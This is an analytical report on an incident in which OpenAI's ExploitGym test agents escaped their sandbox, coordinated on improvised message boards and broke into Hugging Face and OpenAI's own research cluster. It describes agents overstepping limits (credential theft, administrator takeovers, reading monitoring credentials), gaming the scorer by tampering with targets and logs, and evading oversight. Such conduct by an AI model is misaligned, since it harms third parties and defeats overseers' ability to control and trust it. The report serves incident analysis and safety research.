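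On the same day, agents in an unrelated run misused a second service, which gave some runs controlled access to web content. The agents found six Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed, used them to create a repository on the site, and set up a small program there to relay their traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but its agents were already using other people's credentials to write to Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke into its servers.

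After agents took over the package server and overloaded it, OpenAI spent July 5 and 6 repairing the boundary. It removed the login its agents had shared, blocked the weak points it knew about and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. The repair worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6 failed. But an agent got back on the internet within hours of the tests restarting.

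One barrier, OpenAI's network controls, did hold. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, but the network controls blocked it. The agent got out through the package server instead.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that an environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. The record supports Khlaaf more, since nearly every important escape used the package server, which OpenAI has since removed from that research environment. The employee's point matters more for tests that need a shared service, as many do because agents have to install software.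 Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment with current systems.

The worst breach of OpenAI's own boundary came after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. On the morning of July 13, agents regained administrator rights to the package server. On July 19, they used a recently published operating system flaw to take full control of the machine it ran on, then gained administrator rights to a research cluster. This cluster supported the virtual machines in which OpenAI ran its agents, so the agents now administered part of the equipment meant to confine them. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also opened public entry points in OpenAI's cloud systems, which may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to the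 internet.

The escape stopped depending on the agents that had started it. In a separate run that day, agents on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators of the package server again.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

An internal team saw an agent using the improvised notes in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. But the leaders who handled the July outage still did not know what the notes meant.

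The clearest missed chance came on June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A monitoring tool flagged agents that were scanning the research network for openings. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents and correctly concluded that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and get into other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both emphasize this decision. Agents had gained administrator rights to the server on the evening of June 26, but responders did not find signs of this until July 5.

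OpenAI has not explained the decision. One plausible reason is that the staff took the alert as a sign that the test was working, since a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking.

The July 5 response was competent but limited. Responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that only an administrator could have made, took the server offline, and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. They treated the problem as a software flaw. The people who restarted the tests on July 7 either did not ask or could not answer why the agents had exploited the flaw and whether they would look for another. Rebuilding the server erased the message board only as a side effect.

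OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these early warnings "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a post for general readers published the same day that they "should have". "Should have" fits June 27 better, because the responders had the right facts that day and drew the wrong conclusion. Their mistake also supports the view in the title of Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

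An agent first reached the internet from the rebuilt server on July 8. OpenAI did not realise that its agents had escaped until eleven and a half days later. During that time, Hugging Face detected, ended and announced the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI.

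A large part of the reason is that nobody had set up the right monitoring. OpenAI already used AI systems to read the chains of thought of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run these monitors on the ExploitGym tests. The employee who spoke to Booth said that test runs took place on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. OpenAI had therefore switched off the filters on some of its models most capable of hacking and did not monitor their reasoning. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, exercises it ran in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI company had already shown that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

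Responders were slow to act even on the alert that finally worked. It came at 12:03 on July 19, and they began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the 956 secrets, took full control of the host machine and created a new administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent also captured a flag with a working exploit, which was the task the test had set.

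### Stopping them

OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face. The number of attackers first fell sharply in the unexplained mass exit of July 12. METR found that many of the agents that stopped came from two batches with different start times, so a shared time limit is unlikely to explain the exit. METR suspected that an outside process killed the agents, but it did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this, and OpenAI's table of key events has no entry for the exit. If some system at OpenAI did kill them, it was not responding to the attack, which OpenAI did not yet know about.

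The remaining agents still did a lot of damage before Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. Some did not recognize that they had been cut off. One attributed the error messages to an overloaded service and decided to wait.

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could stop its agents, though it took ten days to be sure it had found everything. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages, and ended six workloads that they had started. By the end of that day, nobody could launch ExploitGym. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the internal research model's family. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family,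 which had been seeing little use. The late discovery suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete list of where its own models were running, though there is no sign that agents had hidden this version.

The shutdown worked because the agents still depended on OpenAI. They ran scripts on other people's machines, but the models that directed them ran on OpenAI's hardware, within budgets OpenAI had set. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor METR's describes agents copying model weights out of the company. This absence is weaker evidence for the days after July 13, because METR did not examine that period and the agents had much wider access then. In a September 25 update, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Outsiders could not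 run the model with that data.

OpenAI could therefore have stopped the agents at any time, but for most of the incident it did not know it needed to, so that power was of little use. Its control looks even more fragile because the agents had access to the monitoring tool's credentials. They read those credentials less than three hours after the tool raised the alarm, and there is no report that they used them against it. If agents that wanted to stay hidden had found the credentials a day earlier, they might have been able to interfere with the one system that detected them.

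### Undoing the effects

Most of the technical damage was repairable. OpenAI wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. Hugging Face did similar work. Both companies could cancel stolen credentials, and OpenAI arranged the removal of files that agents had left in public storage.

Agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data to public pages, and nobody can rule out that an outsider downloaded it.

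OpenAI also did not yet know everything it had to undo. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models during training and testing, and its review of past activity was unfinished. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack on Hugging Face as the most severe case of this kind that the company has identified. The notices cover much more than that attack, so the number of recipients does not measure its effects. But after months OpenAI was still identifying what its agents had done to outsiders, so it cannot have reversed all of it.

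### Were the test conditions representative?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The conditions did differ from those of its products. Besides turning off the filters, OpenAI ran the models without the standing instructions it gives its commercial agents to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. It also let some agents reason for far longer than any customer can.

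To estimate how much this mattered, OpenAI built a test after the incident that measures how often a model attacks computers outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. OpenAI also applied auto-review to records of the incident, and the reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. METR did not test the missing filters but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

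OpenAI called the experiments behind the 100-fold figure preliminary, and "can drop" describes what is possible, perhaps in the best case. It attributed the result to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It did not publish the rate before the reduction, so readers cannot tell how many attacks would remain. As a rough illustration, a 100-fold cut would reduce the roughly 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials. But seven agents would have had far less help from one another, so the benefit could be larger than this arithmetic suggests.

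OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the test shows only how well the monitor detects a case it was tuned to detect. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate, which matters because staff learn to ignore a system that often raises false alarms. An alert more than a day before the breach might still have come after the agents took over the Modal container on July 9.

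A bigger doubt is whether anyone would have acted on an alert. OpenAI's staff received one two weeks before the breach and roughly understood what it meant, but they let the run continue. A better monitor would not have changed that decision, though the new response rules might have. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, anyone who wanted the test to continue on June 27 would have had to show that the alert was false.

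Because of the conditions, the incident is poor evidence about how OpenAI's commercial agents behave but much better evidence about AI companies' own testing, where developers have good reasons to remove safeguards and the newest models run first. The conditions were also less rare than OpenAI suggests. The agent that attacked the package server on May 8 was filling in a spreadsheet, and it too had an impossible task and plenty of time.

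### Which definitions does the incident meet?

The incident falls between the strict definitions and the broad ones.

| Definition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026: regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No | OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day it noticed them |
| 2025 edition and Singapore Consensus: no clear path to regaining control | No | OpenAI could switch off the models throughout |
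| EU code: people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Yes, on the wording | The agents ignored the limits of their task, and shutdown depended on a late alert |
| California's loss-of-control clause: death or bodily injury | No | Nobody was hurt |
| Apollo Research's scale | "Deviation", the lowest grade | Real harm, but containable, with no reported losses near $1.4 billion |

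OpenAI had already shut the agents down when it paused some of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It did so at what it called "significant cost", but has published no figure. A critic could object to the first row by counting this as part of the cost of regaining control. But the pauses were meant to prevent another incident, and the same precaution would have made sense after a near miss that hurt nobody.

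The EU result depends on the word "reliably". OpenAI could have shut its agents down at any moment between July 8 and July 19 if somebody had noticed them, but nobody did. A shutdown that depends on luck is not reliable in any useful sense. But the EU wording is so broad that meeting it is weak evidence of how serious an incident was.

The EU's rules may not have applied to the incident, even if it fits their wording. The Next Web points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never sold the internal research model. But OpenAI does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, so the incident may not be fully exempt.

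Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, judge that the case probably falls below the state reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. The most likely exception is California's clause on models that deceive their developers, which may apply if the agents were trying to fool OpenAI and not only the scorer. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said publicly that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and that lobbying then weakened it.

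The incident comes closer to a rogue deployment than to a strict loss of control. Staff had authorised the test runs, but they had not authorised or known about the attack on another company, and nobody oversaw the agents for days. The definition of a rogue deployment leaves it unclear whether this qualifies. Agents also started six workloads on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody at the company had authorised their launch or their activity. OpenAI has not reported that any of these workloads ran an AI model. If one did, it was a rogue deployment on either reading of the definition.

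## Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI asked each agent to exploit one named flaw in one piece of software, which ran in a separate container inside the test. The task didn't require breaking into another company. The agents' written reasoning explains most of how they got from the task to the attack. They were stuck on tasks that often had no solution, and they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them.

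### Impossible tasks and long budgets

METR calls a task impossible if nobody can exploit the software through the flaw that the task names. ExploitGym's creators included such tasks unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. METR cites their estimate that about 30% to 40% of the targets are not. The agent that founded the main message board had one of these tasks. The flaw it had to use affected only output that the program then discarded, so it could not be used to exploit the program. Once the agent had worked this out, it posted its first request for help.

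OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up only 22% of the benchmark, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI's figures do not separate these two causes, which overlap because an agent with a solvable task can finish early and has less time to look for alternatives.

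The creators' estimate implies between 270 and 360 impossible tasks, many more than 198. The creators may have overestimated. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right, so OpenAI's models may also have passed some impossible tasks by routes the creators never intended.

The obvious next steps for an agent stuck on a flaw in public software are to download another version of the software or look online for somebody else's exploit. Both lead to the package server, where agents came across one another's traces. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as time went on. Developers want this persistence in a model that has to work alone for days, but here the agents had no good way to stop. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping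 safely.

### The mistake about the scorer

The agents had the right answers early. Within an hour of the main board being created, one of them suggested that anyone could calculate the flags from public information, without attacking anything. Another later extracted a real flag from its own target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. From then on, agents on the board could produce the flag for any of their tasks.

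The agents could have submitted those flags and passed, but they didn't because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the belief was reasonable. The task instructions told agents to use only the named flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. Some agents had also used the internet access they gained by escaping the sandbox to read ExploitGym's paper and code, which describe a check of this kind, and this helped spread the mistaken belief.

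Agents on the board called the scorer "causal", meaning that it would check how they had got the flag. They expected it to read each transcript, find where the flag first appeared, and disqualify any agent that had seen the flag before capturing it properly. They called such an agent "poisoned". A poisoned agent had the right answer but needed a believable explanation of how it had found it, which had to be false if the task was impossible.

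The board's largest projects all addressed this problem. Agents tried to replace their targets with easier versions, interfere with the scoring, and tamper with their own logs. Most of this required knowing how the scorer worked, but the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Some agents left behind small programs to report to the board while the scorer ran. By early on July 11, the most successful of these programs had revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

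OpenAI calls the whole effort a failed case of "metagaming", in which a model tries to get a higher reward by reasoning about how its developer trains or tests it. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The warning about other methods was meant to prevent cheating, but it made the easy way of cheating, submitting the calculated flag, look useless, so the agents looked for harder ways. If they had known that OpenAI would check only the flag, many of them would probably have submitted the calculated one and stopped. OpenAI would then have had inflated test results and perhaps no break-in.

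### From the scorer to Hugging Face

At about 08:00 on July 9, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing transcripts of another developer's model, GLM-5, attempting CyberGym tasks. The agent asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, and other agents began looking for some. The attack began as an attempt to read these transcripts, which might contain a solution or show how the scorer had treated one.

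As the agents gained more access, their hopes grew, and some came to think that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the software they were supposed to attack. METR could not find out why. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work on the board hoped to put its easier targets in place by finding a way through Hugging Face's network. It assigned other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and the coordinating agent seems to have lost interest in the attack.

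Other agents had vaguer reasons. The agent that first ran code on a Hugging Face server reasoned that it had a large budget to use and that, even if nothing else worked, old logs "could have novel exploration". METR concluded that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something interesting.

METR measured these motives by having its analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on July 11, the hour when the most agents joined. The analysis agents could give each attacking agent several tags.

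| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The average agent received almost four tags, so the difference between 97 and 89 means little. METR's analysis agents also picked a primary motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for roughly 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check the tags in detail, and it found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. A transcript of a successful run could serve either purpose. The sample covers only one hour, several hours after an agent had found the first flaw in Hugging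 Face's systems, so it may not represent the agents that started the attack.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to find solutions online. Its August post calls this "a primary driver" of the incident, and its technical report also describes agents trying to cheat this way. But the August post also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer and says that in many cases this reasoning kept the attack going.

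METR's emphasis fits the agents' situation better. Many of them were already very confident that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal, and they could already calculate the flag. Searching for solutions still explains much of what the agents did, especially at the beginning, when they were looking through datasets.

A developer can prevent answer theft by keeping answers off the internet, but these agents would still have had a reason to attack anything they associated with the scorer. Their interest in the scorer also makes the case closer to the reward-seeking threat model.

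### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched the training records of the models involved and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it get the original, which it copied into its answer. In its chain of thought, it noted a possible "grading integrity issue" but dismissed it with "We just need solve. Fine.", and it received a reward for the copied answer.

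Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a mock social media site. The site gave it no way to set the time, so the agent explored its environment, gave itself full administrator rights and changed the time directly. OpenAI says that training also rewarded cases like this one. An agent rewarded in such cases learns to look for other tools when the permitted ones do not work.

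OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which it gave agents an official tool for working together. The internal research model had also trained when agents had the first message boards and could reach the internet through the package server, so it may have had some practice before ExploitGym.

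These findings are plausible but not proven. OpenAI writes only that the rewarded probing "may have contributed". Each of its charts covers one training run, and the chart for probing covers only part of its run. A more capable agent would also find more openings even if it had never been rewarded for probing. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train a second copy of the model without those rewards and give it the same test. METR did not examine training, so this part of the account depends on OpenAI.

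Controlled experiments support the general mechanism. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four small games, each with a deliberate loophole, and models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

A trait can also spread when the scoring rules never mention it, as long as it tends to occur in attempts that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. (Covariance measures how far two things rise and fall together.)

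Suppose a hypothetical agent probes its environment in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 30% of the attempts with probing and 10% of those without. The average success rate is 12% and the covariance is 0.018, so the formula gives an increase of 15 percentage points, which raises probing to 25% of attempts. If the success rates stay the same, probing rises to 50% after another round and 75% after a third. Real training moves in the same direction in much smaller steps.

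The paper illustrates this with a simple model that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward formula included none of them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying a method like this to the internal research model's training records could help show how much the rewarded probing contributed to the rise OpenAI observed.

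### Habit or reasoning about the score

Training could have produced the agents' behaviour in two ways. The agents may have picked up habits, such as looking for credentials, because these had raised their scores in training. Or they may have learned to work out what would score well and do it. The second possibility is more worrying, because such a model would behave well only where it expected good behaviour to score well.

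Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader (the program that scores the model's output) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other's said the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting what they do.

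The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

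The ExploitGym agents showed the same kind of sensitivity in a real case. Most of them had the correct answer, but a false belief about the scorer kept them from stopping. Habit alone does not explain that well. A wish to follow the rules doesn't either, because an agent that cared about using the named flaw could have reported that its task was impossible. But there was no comparison group of agents that knew how OpenAI really scored the test, and o3 is an older model than the ones in the attack.

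The laboratory result may not hold for every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this type of training, but the effect did not appear. One possible reason is that the training differed. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied, because working out what the scorer rewards can help in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one.

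Højmark and colleagues also distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. The second kind would be a form of scheming, but their method can't tell which kind a model is. None of the reasons in METR's count concerns avoiding retraining or gaining influence after the test, so scheming is a poor explanation for this attack. The agents that sacrificed their own score to help their peers don't fit a simple account of reward-seeking either.

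### Rogue or obedient?

News reports often called the agents "rogue", but experts disagreed about whether the word was accurate. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Woodward said, adding that the agent's way out was to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had developed malicious goals. Hobbhahn said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

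Woodward is right that the attack grew out of the assigned task. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the available evidence shows no sign of a rebellion. But instead of exploiting the particular flaw that OpenAI had asked them to exploit, they were trying to make it look as if they had.

They also knew that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Some agents hesitated and a few refused, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

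This evidence rules out a general misunderstanding, but it doesn't show how many agents understood. METR looked for such evidence in only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn from the early set that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. METR also searched the larger set for agents that considered warning a person about the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, none of which gave a warning. One dismissed the idea because reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

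A defender of Woodward's view could answer that a model can write that something is out of scope without this much affecting what it does next. That may well be true, but it makes the agents less reliable than if they had misunderstood the limits. Clearer instructions would have fixed a misunderstanding, but these agents described the limit correctly and still crossed it. Instructions may still help, since OpenAI gives its commercial agents standing instructions to stay within bounds, and these agents ran without them.

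The word "rogue" therefore fits the agents' conduct but misleads readers about their motives. Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree less than they seem to, because both describe an agent that pursued its task in ways nobody had approved. Scientific American's article appeared before the August reports, so neither had seen the agents' reasoning at the time.

### Does the case support instrumental convergence?

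The main objection to the instrumental-convergence argument is that systems with narrow, finite goals have little use for power. The ExploitGym agents are a good test of that objection because they had a very narrow goal, to pass one task.

The agents sought access anyway. METR tagged 66 of the 100 agents as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials beyond any particular dataset. OpenAI describes some agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued information, credentials and other capabilities that might help the group. This supports the reply that a modest goal still creates pressure to gather resources when success is uncertain. Solving their tasks would have satisfied the agents, but the tasks were impossible, so the agents had a reason to keep looking for more access for as long as their budgets lasted.

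This pressure did not make the agents protect their own runs. Some knowingly risked ending their runs to collect information about the scorer. One still had a very large budget, but judged its prospects "maybe already near zero" and agreed to the experiment. This is compatible with the argument, because an agent that thinks it has already failed has little to protect. But it means the incident does not support the more alarming prediction that such agents will fight to keep running.

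Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a drive to score well could still lead to AI taking power away from people, although its author calls the analysis speculative. The attack makes the early part of such a scenario more plausible, because agents trying to get a better test result gained administrator rights over another company's machines.

Some of the agents' access-seeking may instead have been habit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) discusses a related problem, in which the reward doesn't separate what people want for its own sake from what they want only as a means to it.

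There is evidence for both explanations. The coordinating agent apparently stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it found no link to its task, which suggests that it sought access as a means of completing the task. On July 13, other agents gained administrator rights to the package server, but METR could not tell whether they used those rights during the period it studied. A clearer test would give agents an impossible task and accessible credentials that plainly could not help them complete it. If the agents took the credentials anyway, that would suggest they were acting from habit rather than reasoning about their goal.

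## What does the agents' cooperation show?

OpenAI meant each ExploitGym agent to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 of them shared files, took assignments from one another and, in some cases, risked their own test results so that others could learn something. The incident shows that agents can cooperate against instructions, but how worrying this is depends on why they did it.

### From a request for help to an organisation

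METR traced the main message board to a single agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had noticed many other agents using the package server, so when it got stuck, it left a one-line message there naming its task and asking for ideas. Agents that were looking for ways to cheat through the server soon found the message and replied, and one of them wrote, "We've found other agents!"

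The founding agent misunderstood its own part in this and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at once. It was partly right, because other agents had set up the earlier, less popular board without its help. OpenAI also found that as early as May 12, an agent missing a file had left a note asking others to upload it. Stopping one unusual agent therefore probably wouldn't have prevented a message board.

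METR sorted what agents posted between July 7 and July 13 by type.

| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims on a task and orders to wait | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Only about one post in twenty was classified as coordination. The true share is probably higher, because posts were sorted mainly by how they began, so an order inside a reply would count as information. Still, the agents seem to have used the board mostly to ask and answer questions.

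The agents also developed conventions, and the useful ones spread by imitation. On the evening of July 9, one agent created a mailbox, a separate place for other agents to leave it messages, but none used it. Five hours later a second agent created its own, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. Agents with the same task began using that mailbox, others copied the idea, and by the end of July 13 mailboxes held about 19,500 messages.

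Agents assigned owners to shared files and machines to avoid disrupting one another's work. They posted HOLD to make others wait and VETO to block a plan. In one team, an owner stopped responding just as its file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It checked how long the team had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent followed the procedure in name only, giving others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes plan before going ahead.

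On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who wrote them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. One agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature. Even a valid signature proved only which agent sent an order, and no agent on the board had the right to order an attack.

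### The agent that inherited the project

On the morning of July 9, a new agent with the same task as the founding agent reached the board. The new agent had a much larger budget, so the founding agent decided to hand over its work and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], used the file to skip a line of research its predecessor had already covered. It then began delegating, reasoning that it should "not own everything".

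The successor directed hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. But it never controlled the whole group, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11 as other coordinators became more active.

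An agent's plans normally end with its run, but here they passed to agents that had more time. On July 19, agents using a different model found the first group's messages and built on them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that, according to OpenAI's report, the later agents finally managed to load the easier targets that the first group had built. Developers who want to end such a project therefore have to remove the shared messages as well as the agents.

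### Experiments that could end a run

Much of the research on the board depended on agents willing to damage their own chances. The hidden programs that reported on the scorer could help only the agents still running, and if one malfunctioned, the agent that had set it up could fail its task. Testing the plan to swap in easier targets was riskier still, because an agent had to disable its real target and could not restore it if the easier one failed to load.

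The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. METR found that recruiters sometimes applied heavy pressure. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to disable its target but then tried to delay for two hours. The recruiter replied that KAM1196A was already "poisoned" because it had seen the calculated flag, so it had no score to lose, while the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that in fairness it should go ahead. It decided to do so, though METR could not confirm that it did. In a similar case, one agent allowed another to proceed only if the other accepted "permadeath".

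Some experiments probably ended agents' runs. One agent agreed to try to force its container to reset, announced the test, and never posted again. Other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. On the evening of July 9, seven agents stopped within five minutes, apparently because several of them had tried the same risky experiment, though METR did not confirm the cause.

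Dwarkesh Podcast notes that it is disputed whether these were real sacrifices. Most volunteers had little time left, believed that they were poisoned, or both, so they thought they were giving up very little. The agent that had first proposed the hidden programs thought it had something to lose, and it backed out of a more ambitious version just before submitting its own answer. It was over 90% confident that the calculated flag would work. It estimated that the experiment could help in less than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of ruining its run.

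But an agent that cared only about its own score would not have volunteered if doing so lowered its expected score even slightly. Suppose a poisoned agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By running the experiment, it would lose 0.01 expected passes, and the other agents would gain three. Agents that volunteered on these terms were giving some weight to other agents' results. METR also found few explicit trades of favours and noticed no agents that took help while leaving the shared work to others.

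### Joining the attack, and refusing

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. The overall proportion, 700 of 1,200, is lower, probably because some agents had already stopped or arrived late. Some of the 90% may have taken part only briefly, and METR counted as participation any activity that clearly served the attack, such as searching for exposed credentials.

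The figure also comes from an unusual group of agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them used the board. Among agents that had already broken one rule, very few held back from a much more serious violation, but this doesn't mean that nine in ten OpenAI agents will join an attack if others invite them. Not all the agents on the board were desperate, since some had solvable tasks, including the one that confirmed that the calculated flags were correct.

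A few agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another realised that a peer was uploading malicious datasets and decided to stay away. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. Other agents set narrower limits. One had a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, but continued the intrusion with other stolen credentials.

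The group showed restraint most clearly when deciding whether to send an email. An agent found that it could send email from the Modal container and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first one obeyed.

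The veto came from agent 38148C. Except for the capital letter, its name matches that of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset. If they are the same agent, it objected to sending a stranger a polite email but not to breaking into a company's servers. Training may have taught it to recognise social engineering as forbidden in a way that did not carry over to hacking during a hacking test. Whether or not they are the same, one agent's veto could change what another did, so agents could spread restraint as well as misconduct, though on this board they mostly spread misconduct.

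### Conflicts and false theories

The agents were less efficient than their talk of owners, holds and teams suggests. They overwrote one another's files and duplicated work. One complained that another agent's programs were blocking its queue and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents mostly obeyed holds and vetoes, but some of the failures were serious enough that agents treated others as reckless or hostile.

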